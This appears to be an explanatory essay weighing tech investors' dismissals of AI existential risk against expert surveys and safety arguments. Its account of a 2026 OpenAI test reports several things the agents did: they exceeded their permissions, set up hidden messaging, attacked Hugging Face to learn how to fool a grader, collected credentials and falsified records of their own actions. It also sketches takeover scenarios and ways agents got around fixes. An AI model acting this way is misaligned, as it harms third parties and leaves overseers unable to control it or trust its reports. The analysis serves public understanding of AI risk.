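# Why some prominent investors play down the danger of AI, and how their view compares with surveys of experts

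## What is being compared: investors' claims and experts' answers

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone or permanently take decisions out of human hands. Several of the best-known technology investors think this fear is mistaken, self-serving or a distraction from worse dangers. They include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI; Peter Thiel, the first outside investor in Facebook; and Michael Burry, the hedge fund manager whose bet against American housing before 2008 is depicted in the film *The Big Short*. Researchers have surveyed AI scientists, safety specialists and forecasters on the same danger, and their answers vary widely. The investors' views are hard to compare with the survey results because the investors mostly make arguments, while the surveys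 mostly collect numbers and rankings.

The argument goes back to online forums of the 1990s, and it reached the general public in 2026. In July about 700 of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked into another company during a test. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Tom's Guide in *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling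 B.S*. In late November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Who the investors are, and why people listen to them

"Investor" here covers several kinds of people. Venture capitalists raise money from others and buy stakes in young private companies, expecting a few successes to pay for many failures. Hedge fund managers trade mostly in listed securities and can profit when prices fall. Large private shareholders invest their own money. Chief executives such as Amodei and Altman also raise capital, but they speak as people who build the technology, and in September 2026 they opposed the investors who played down its danger.

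The investors' views differ. Reid Hoffman, who, like Khosla, invested early in OpenAI, said in 2023 that the risks deserved attention but that the important thing was not to "fumble the future". Burry has warned of an AI bubble, while venture capitalists interviewed for the Indian Express article *Why Silicon Valley says an AI bubble could be good for innovation* rather welcomed one.

These investors' opinions matter partly because of what they fund. Andreessen's firm manages over $100 billion, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, and has put billions into AI start-ups. Venture funding across all sectors, including AI, came to $413 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Indian Express, which cited the data company PitchBook.

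Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz also gave $116 million in political donations over the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. They were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group wanted a single national approach to AI regulation and planned to spend up to $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

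It spent at least $54 million, including $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won in November, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but many of them held safe seats, so the win rate is weak evidence of influence. Public First, a rival group that Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

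Some can reach government or the public more directly. Andreessen joined President Trump's council of science advisers in March 2026 and has made his case on Joe Rogan's podcast. Thiel funded J.D. Vance's Senate campaign and has lectured on AI, regulation and the Antichrist in San Francisco and Rome.

### Five claims inside one phrase

"The danger of AI is overstated" can mean at least five things.

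- **(a) Catastrophe is close to impossible.** In an essay of June 2023 on the website of a16z, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". AI, on his account, is code that people own and control, and it wants nothing.
- **(b) Catastrophe is possible, but other dangers are larger.** Khosla told a conference in December 2023 that the chance of "sentient AI" killing humanity was about the same as that of an asteroid destroying us all, and that China was a risk orders of magnitude higher. Robison (2023) reported the remarks in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*. An opinion piece of his from the month before, which Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, has a graded list: sentient AI and asteroids are vanishingly small risks, global biological warfare a medium one, and a technologically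 superior China a large one, along with cyberwar and AI that manipulates voters.
- **(c) The remedy is worse than the risk.** Thiel's fear is of what people would build in order to feel safe. Global control of computing power, he said in remarks that Deseret News (2025) quoted, would take a one-world government that logs every keystroke. In a later essay he and Sam Wolfe portrayed the Antichrist as an administrator who uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*.
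- **(d) The warnings are a sales pitch.** Burry called the September push for a slowdown "self-serving". A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful is also advertising the power, he argued, and a slower race protects whoever is ahead.
- **(e) The risk may be real, but it cannot guide an investment.** Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. "No," he said. When AI shares fell that November, the early-stage investor David Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, put it down to unsustainable capital spending.

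People switch between these claims without noticing, and Andreessen's essay alone contains versions of the first four. But evidence against one claim may not weaken the others. If it became clear that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, that would undermine Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals, but Khosla could still say that China is the bigger problem. If most experts put the chance of extinction at 5%, that would contradict Khosla's asteroid comparison, provided the experts' estimates are reliable. He could still rank China as the greater danger, since he may put that danger above 5%.

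Thiel's argument doesn't depend on a low probability of disaster. Someone could put the chance at one in five and still refuse to live under a government that watches every computer. Answering that person requires showing what the proposed safeguards would involve, and surveys about extinction don't help with that. Burry's point about motive has even less to do with the size of the risk, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. The investors' professional indifference is compatible even with near-certain doom, because no portfolio pays out if civilisation ends. Peck's summary is that existential risk is hard to hedge.

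The investors' claims also contradict each other. Burry's post of 14 September, which the Hong Kong newspaper am730 reproduced in *沽注一擲原型*, begins by asserting that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) "are not AI and won't be AGI", so there is nothing to slow down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Andreessen had told Rogan earlier in the year that AGI was already here and that the newest models were "as smart as a person", as reported in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. Rapid progress counts against Burry's reason for calm, which is that the technology is weak, but not against Andreessen's, which depends on AI having no goals, however clever it gets.

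Many people who don't manage investment funds hold some of these views too. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, treats the danger as real but distant and would put more urgent harms first, a position similar to Khosla's. It argued partly that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Fourteen months later, Amodei called for a slowdown, citing models' growing ability to help build their successors. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy but insists that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

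### What the dangers are

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. In forecasting studies, a *catastrophe* is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people, about 800 million, within a few years. Extinction is much worse than catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster will usually give catastrophe the higher probability, and the two figures are not interchangeable. But if AI systems took control permanently without killing many people, that would be an existential disaster and not a catastrophe under the forecasters' definition.

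There are two main routes to such outcomes. One is *loss of control*, in which AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Brookings gives a small, harmless example of how this starts. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, assuming that this would lead it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. The worry is about the same gap between what developers specify and what they want, but in a system far more capable than they are. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. It would not need to be conscious or hate anyone, so Khosla's phrase "sentient AI" poorly describes what most worried researchers have in mind.

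*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for bad ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Andreessen agreed in his essay that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and Khosla's list of large risks includes cyberwar and the manipulation of voters. A survey question about harm from AI in general therefore covers dangers that both men accept, so a high answer to it does not refute them, though a high answer to a question only about loss of control might.

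*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An estimate means little without a stated outcome and time span. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave both when he put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade. Common Dreams reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity, without a time span. The time span matters because 10% within ten years is a far more alarming forecast than 10% at any time in the future.

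### What a survey can measure

Survey researchers have asked experts two kinds of question. They ask for probabilities, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by a given year. They also ask what worries experts, who pick from a list of harms or rate their concern on a scale.

Experts can agree on how likely extinction is and still disagree on whether it is their main concern. Of two scientists who both put it at 3%, one might name it as her greatest worry because the loss would be total, while the other names false information because it is spreading now and he can think of something to do about it. So a survey in which few experts choose extinction as their main concern does not show that they think it close to impossible. Such a result is relevant to claims about priorities, like Khosla's, but hardly to Andreessen's. A probability of extinction, in turn, does not show how experts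 rank that risk unless they are also asked about others, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Survey results depend partly on who answers. *AI researchers* are people who publish research on AI, most of whom do not work on safety. *Safety specialists* are people whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. *Superforecasters* have an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments and usually no special knowledge of the subject. A *selection effect* can distort the results from any of these groups, because those who answer a survey, or who enter a field, differ from those who do not. For example, people seldom take up safety work if they think there is no danger. *Framing effects* can also distort results, when the wording of a question, or the question before it, changes the answers.

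Open letters are not surveys of either kind. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that serious people hold this view, but not what share of the field does, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined to sign.

Finally, a survey's headline figure depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The *median*, the middle answer, is 5%. The *mean*, or average, is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer had been 12% instead of 82%, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would not change. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean reflects how extreme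 the outlying answers are. A journalist could also correctly report that two in five researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

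## The claim that AI is a tool and the fear of it a panic

Andreessen made his case in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words that a16z published in June 2023. Later that month he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and because the hysterics had a bigger voice than calmer people (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

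### Intelligence, panics and Prohibition

Andreessen begins with the claim that smarter people do better in almost everything social scientists have measured, from health and income to parenting. He estimates that intelligence applied to science, medicine and law has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He argues that AI will add to the intelligence people can use, so it should improve all these outcomes, and concludes that developing and spreading it is a moral obligation.

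This assumes that AI will work for people, which worried researchers dispute. Intelligence has served people well because they used it for their own purposes, and more of it in a machine helps them only if the machine works for them. The conclusion therefore depends on his later argument that AI cannot do otherwise. Without that argument, the same history is less comforting, since intelligence also gave humans power over other species.

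He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, by which he means a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He grants that many technologies have had bad results, and that a panic may start with a legitimate concern that people then exaggerate.

Past false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of a new alarm, but they don't prove it false. The record is also bound to look reassuring, because it can't include a technology that killed everyone. And the spread of panic is a poor explanation for fear among the people who built the systems. Andreessen explains their fear differently, borrowing the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

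Andreessen then uses an idea from economics to explain the push for regulation. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, had two kinds of supporter. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining people. "Bootleggers" sold liquor illegally and profited because the ban had closed their lawful competitors. In the debate over AI regulation, the Baptists are people who truly fear the technology, and the Bootleggers are those who would gain from rules that keep rivals out. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up benefiting the companies they are meant to restrain.

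The theory helps predict who will gain from a law, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Andreessen accepts this, writing that Bootleggers exploit Baptists even when the Baptists are right. He also stretches the term "Bootlegger", which means someone who profits from the ban itself, to cover anyone who draws a salary or a grant for studying AI risk. Such people may well have an interest in keeping attention on the subject, but they would not gain from a cartel of AI companies. If any financial interest is enough to make someone a Bootlegger, the same suspicion applies to investors who would lose money under regulation.

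### The harms other than extinction

Andreessen says that questioning motives isn't enough, and he answers five feared harms in turn. He rejects four and accepts one.

One fear Andreessen addresses is that AI will ruin society by spreading hate speech and misinformation. He admits that every country bans some content and that any platform will have some limits. But he says he saw in the fights over social media that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists keep demanding that it restrict more. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". His argument is about who should set the limits, and it fits poorly with his view of AI as an ordinary tool, which would not have that much control.

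On jobs, he accuses the pessimists of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things, and this demand creates new jobs. Workers who use the machines also produce more, so employers compete to pay them more. He extends this argument to a world in which AI replaces all existing labour, saying that prices would fall almost to zero, spending power would soar and new industries would hire "as many people and AI as they could". The extension is weaker than the historical argument, because in the past people moved to work that machines could not do, and he doesn't explain why employers would still want people if AI could do the new jobs as well.

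On inequality, he argues that owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. He cites Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models.

The only harm he accepts is misuse. He argues that most misuse is already a crime, so governments should enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. A ban would not work, he says, because AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn, and stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. He ends by calling Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk.

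### The category error

Andreessen gives the fear that AI will kill everyone a longer answer. He traces it to old stories, from Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. Then he calls it a category error, which in philosophy means crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have, as if someone asked what the number seven weighs. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

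1. To decide to kill people, a thing needs motives of its own.
2. Animals and humans have such motives because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival.
3. AI did not evolve in that way and is not alive. It is code that people build, own and control.
4. So AI has no goals, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

He also criticises the believers' method, asking what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says they mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen. His questions were reasonable in 2023, when much of the case for loss of control rested on thought experiments and small demonstrations, such as the racing-game agent that went in circles. He also compares the worried community to an apocalypse cult and objects to its more extreme proposals, including air strikes on data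 centres, but neither point affects whether step 2 is true.

In 2026 Andreessen reached the same conclusion and added an argument. That January his firm reissued a 2023 conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2026), which suggests that he still stands by it. In April he argued that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy, according to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). In May he told Joe Rogan that AI aids human thinking rather than replacing it, and that he expected its effects to be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026).

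The argument that change will be slow is weaker than the argument that AI cannot have goals. If AI cannot have goals, people are safe from it however fast it spreads, whereas slow change keeps them safe only for a while. The comparison with a toaster is also a poor one if the newest models are as smart as a person, as he told Rogan.

### Danger without life or desire

Safety researchers mostly agree with Andreessen that AI is not alive, and their argument doesn't need it to be. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent's queen. It captures the queen because that makes winning more likely, and if one line of attack fails it tries another. Applied to more capable systems, the argument runs like this:

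1. A system can pursue a goal without being alive or feeling anything. It only has to choose actions by whether they bring about some result, and try others when those fail.
2. A few things help with almost any goal, among them information, access to other computers, and not being stopped.
3. A capable system will therefore tend to seek these things, even against its developers' instructions, unless training or safeguards prevent it.
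4. Developers will build systems far more capable than today's before they can reliably prevent this.
5. Such systems could gain more power than people would be able to take back.
6. So AI could end human control, or human life, although nobody built it to and nothing in it hates anyone.

Researchers call the second premise instrumental convergence, because systems with different goals would converge on the same useful means. In 2026, Geoffrey Hinton made a version of the argument, warning that AI could develop subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, with no bad actor involved (NDTV Profit, 2026).

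Andreessen rejects the first premise by denying that AI has goals, but this works only if a goal has to be felt. He could accept that AI has goals in some other sense and lose little, because his remark that people control AI is also an objection to premise 4. Whether people will keep control, though, is a question about engineering and institutions that a definition of life can't answer.

The first two premises are hard to reject, and most of the disagreement is about the other three. Two people can accept nearly the same argument and still differ greatly in how worried they are. Someone who gave each of those three premises an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the probability of the danger at one in eight. Someone who gave premises 3 and 4 the same odds but premise 5 only one chance in a hundred would put it at one in 400.

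### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally tested premise 3 while measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a set of puzzles called ExploitGym, in which an agent had to exploit one named flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from each other and off the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

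Some of the puzzles had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol,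 which was already on the market.

The investigators worked largely from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a task. When the investigators write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are using shorthand for what the agents wrote in that reasoning and then did.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, contrary to early reports that they were looking for them. But the agents had concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the answers and fail any that had cheated. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 had this as their main motive, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the investigators had no time to check this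 classification carefully. The grader actually made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, but most of those carried on. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. The investigators found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. These were small trials aimed at the grader, and there was little sign of agents trying to deceive people.

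Some of this behaviour is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's view that motives require evolution. Agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, as premise 2 predicts. It traced the unauthorised messaging to earlier training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them, which may have strengthened the habit. Trial and reward seems to have done, in systems that are not alive, part of what Andreessen thinks only natural selection can do.

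The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

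OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The incident supports the claim that a system can pursue a goal against instructions and seek access in the process. It also partly answers Andreessen's question about testing, because researchers can now measure how often a model does this and whether a given safeguard stops it.

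The episode is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their reasoning showed no sign of wanting to harm anyone. They got in each other's way, held false beliefs about their situation and, in the days the investigators studied, never found the general method of cheating they were after. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. But the agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, so the episode gives little reassurance about premise 4 either. It hardly bears on premise 5, because breaking into a company for a few days is very different from holding power that nobody can take back.

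Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She fears that agents could gain a hidden, lasting presence in an AI company, perhaps within six months, and bring later, more capable models into it. As the company handed them more of its work, they could come to control how it built new systems. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems. Each step is conceivable, but the July agents completed none of them, and her figure is an impression, without a method that others could check.

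One reader commented under her essay that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description. The reader suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information had become a useful way to do that. This is close to the safety researchers' own argument, though the reader meant it as a simpler explanation.

### Engineering faults and the comparison with aviation

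Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI and one of the field's best-known figures, saw the same events as "engineering problems to be solved". NDTV Profit reported that he compared AI to flying. Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, he said, but engineers kept finding and fixing faults until flying became safe, and AI is in the middle of that process. Ng also rejects talk of AI having a will of its own. If someone dents a wall with a hammer, he said, nobody blames the hammer, and companies have a reason to say "my rogue AI did it".

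Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford, is just as dismissive of the extreme scenario. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to think these systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He wants people to focus on near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity. But none of the six steps above involves a machine waking up and resenting its treatment, which is the scenario he rejects.

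Much of the evidence supports Ng. OpenAI had set impossible tasks, left out safeguards it already had and missed its chances to intervene. Agents had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These failures are ordinary, and the usual remedies would probably have prevented this incident.

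The comparison with a hammer is weaker because a person chooses what a hammer hits, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Ng is right that the people who run AI systems should answer for the damage, and OpenAI can be fully responsible for what its agents did. But holding the company to account afterwards would not have helped its staff predict where the agents would go next.

Aviation is a better guide, but unlike a faulty aircraft, an AI agent can look for ways around a fix. OpenAI rebuilt the system that the agents had been misusing on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July new agents had found another way to exchange messages through it. Such fixes may have to withstand agents that search for weak points, and more capable models would be better at finding them.

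Aviation also became safe by learning from crashes, which people could study afterwards. That method suits failures like the one in July, but not a failure that ended human control, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Ng's comparison therefore holds as long as small accidents keep happening before large ones and people notice them. So far, they have kept happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Cotra doubts that this will last, since future agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play the problem down.

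Air safety also depends on investigators who don't need the airline's permission. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine the worst. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further and asked for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. In July's case, OpenAI invited the investigators in and agreed seven questions with them. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is the sort of thing an air-accident inquiry exists to establish. OpenAI looked into that itself.

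## The claim that rival states, stagnation and world government are worse

Khosla and Thiel both accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that trying to escape the danger will lead to a worse one. Khosla fears that an authoritarian rival will have the best AI. Thiel fears that frightened people will agree to a world government, and that the economy will stop growing.

### Khosla on asteroids and China

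In December 2023, Khosla compared killer AI to a fatal asteroid and said the subject was "sort of not worthy of a conversation", Robison reported. Taken literally, the comparison implies that extinction by AI is extremely unlikely, because asteroids that large arrive many millions of years apart. He wanted his audience to worry instead about China using thousands of bots to try to sway individual voters. He also said that over the next 25 years, whoever won the AI race would win the economic race.

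That May, he had argued that China would benefit if the United States slowed or paused its research, according to Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*. His fullest statement is *AI*, a long essay on the Khosla Ventures website, which he wrote around the time of the 2024 American election. In it, he argues that AI will be the most valuable technology of the next two decades, both for war and cyberattacks and for things every country wants, such as free doctors and tutors. He expects the leading country to supply these to everyone else and to turn its economic power into political power, until it can "likely anoint the world's political system". He says that China has declared its intention to win, that its government can force the pace, and that China will set the terms on which the world uses AI if America slows down. Khosla concludes that leadership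 in AI deserves a wartime mobilisation and that slowing down could be "the greatest risk we could possibly take".

Khosla's argument is weakest where it moves from selling technology to choosing other countries' political systems. Gordon (2026) notes in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* that Airbnb already runs its customer-service chatbot on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb remains an American company under American law. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so the supplier can't easily cut off anyone who already has a copy. Dependence would be more serious if a country's hospitals, schools and army all ran on systems that a foreign government could change or switch off, which is closer to what Khosla has in mind.

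He expects China to do most of its harm with AI, so the two dangers he compares, China and AI, overlap. In the essay, he imagines bots holding private conversations with Western voters, and calls China "the fastest way the doomers' nightmares come true". He thinks AI is much more dangerous in the wrong hands than in itself. In safety researchers' terms, he ranks misuse by a hostile state above loss of control.

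That correction changes the description of his view more than its conclusion. If a rival could do so much harm with AI, a country has more reason not to fall behind. The conclusion fails only if people might lose control of AI no matter who builds it, and Khosla gives several reasons for thinking they won't. He cites the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that current systems cannot set their own goals. He expects many AI systems to exist and doubts that all of them would turn on humanity at once. He also has faith in safety research and wants governments to require off switches once researchers have tested them. He rejects the idea that a very clever system might fail to understand its instructions: "Either AI is powerful enough to understand and follow our direction or it isn't."

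But a system can understand an instruction and not follow it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Having multiple agents provided no safety in that case, though they all came from OpenAI, and systems from rival companies might cooperate less readily.

### How far Khosla has moved

Khosla has softened his language since 2023 but still ranks China as a bigger risk than AI. The essay calls independent, malevolent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" in one place, but elsewhere calls it a small risk that distracts people from China. *AI* (Khosla, 2025), a set of slides from the following May, proposed to "overfund" safety research without stopping progress, and still named China as the biggest risk. He said in a March interview, Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), that America was in a "techno-economic war" with China and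 that he mostly agreed with President Trump's policy on AI, though with little else Trump did.

That June the writer and podcaster Sam Harris suggested that Khosla wasn't very concerned about AI escaping human control. Khosla replied that nobody could completely discount such a risk and that he wouldn't dismiss it. His "much bigger concern", he told Harris (2026) in *When Robots Take Over*, was strong AI in the hands of Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. This is a real change from "not worthy of a conversation", though he still thinks losing control of AI is much the smaller risk.

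Khosla's case against China rests on the value of democracy, yet one of his main worries is that voters in a democracy will choose to slow AI down. In March he told a Washington conference that politics is the biggest threat to the adoption of AI, Munis (2026) reported in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*. He expects fear of AI to be the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and he doesn't think this fear is baseless. He told Harris that about half of Americans could be unemployed or underemployed by 2035 if companies simply did what was most efficient. He wants the government to redistribute the gains so that voters will put up with the disruption.

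Khosla's forecasts also make the risk of losing control harder to dismiss. He expects AI to match every function of the human brain within ten years. He told Harris that when AI is better than people at almost everything, nobody can assume that the future of work will resemble the past. The same reasoning applies to control, because people have been able to switch off every earlier machine, but none of those machines could think better than its operators.

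### Whether the larger danger justifies a race

Harris objected that if there were a reasonable chance that the two countries were racing towards a cliff, Khosla probably wouldn't be worrying about China winning. Harris concluded that Khosla must think the chance is low, and Khosla agreed.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that answer. To choose between racing and slowing down, it isn't enough to know which danger is larger. It also matters how much each policy would change each danger. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by an amount R and raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by an amount A. Let D and E stand for how bad those two outcomes would be. Leaving aside every other cost and benefit, racing is the better choice only if

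R × D > A × E

In an invented example, the chance of Chinese dominance is 20% if America races and 40% if it slows down, while the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% if it races and 3% if it slows down. Chinese dominance is the more likely danger in both cases, as Khosla says. R is 20 percentage points and A is 2, so racing makes sense only for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be more than a tenth as bad as human extinction. Many people would fall on each side of that question.

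If an AI catastrophe were as unlikely as a fatal asteroid, racing could add only a minute amount of risk and would almost certainly be the better choice. Khosla's argument therefore depends heavily on the asteroid comparison. Now that he no longer dismisses the risk, he needs some estimate of how much a race would add to it, because even a "low" risk might be too high to justify racing.

Khosla also needs to say how bad Chinese dominance would be. If AI let a dictatorship watch everyone and put down every revolt for good, that would be an existential catastrophe and could be nearly as bad as extinction. But influence over trade and technology in Southeast Asia, which he often mentions, is a far smaller loss. He told Fortune that he couldn't argue that China's was a bad system, only that he didn't like it and preferred democracy. It was a passing remark, and his essay is much harsher, but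 few people would accept a noticeable risk of extinction to avoid a system they merely dislike.

The cliff objection has a weakness too. If China would carry on alone and cause a catastrophe for everyone, America gains nothing by stopping first. A slowdown by one country reduces the risk only if the other also slows down, or if the leader uses the extra time to find better safeguards that both then adopt. Chinese companies have released models that approach the leading American ones, according to Gordon, so an American slowdown might gain less time than its supporters hope, and American speed might gain less of a lead than Khosla hopes.

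### Accidents in a race

A race could also make AI more dangerous for the countries in it. Testing a system delays its release, and a developer with a rival close behind may lose its lead if it waits, so it tests less. The rival sees this and does the same. Both then take risks that neither would have taken alone, and neither gains much, because their relative positions don't change.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner while trying to catch up with Airbus. Passengers died as a result. Competition between states could encourage similar behaviour with more at stake. Khosla came close to saying this in 2023, when he argued that China's willingness to take risks and make more mistakes could give it an edge. If the more careless country tends to win, any country determined to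 win will have to become more careless.

Competition doesn't always work this way. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and he points out that Meta delayed one of its own AI products over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. He is right about faults that would drive customers away or lead to lawsuits. But companies have less incentive to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and the incentive offers little protection against one that would kill everyone, since no lawsuit could follow. Governments in a race face even less pressure from customers.

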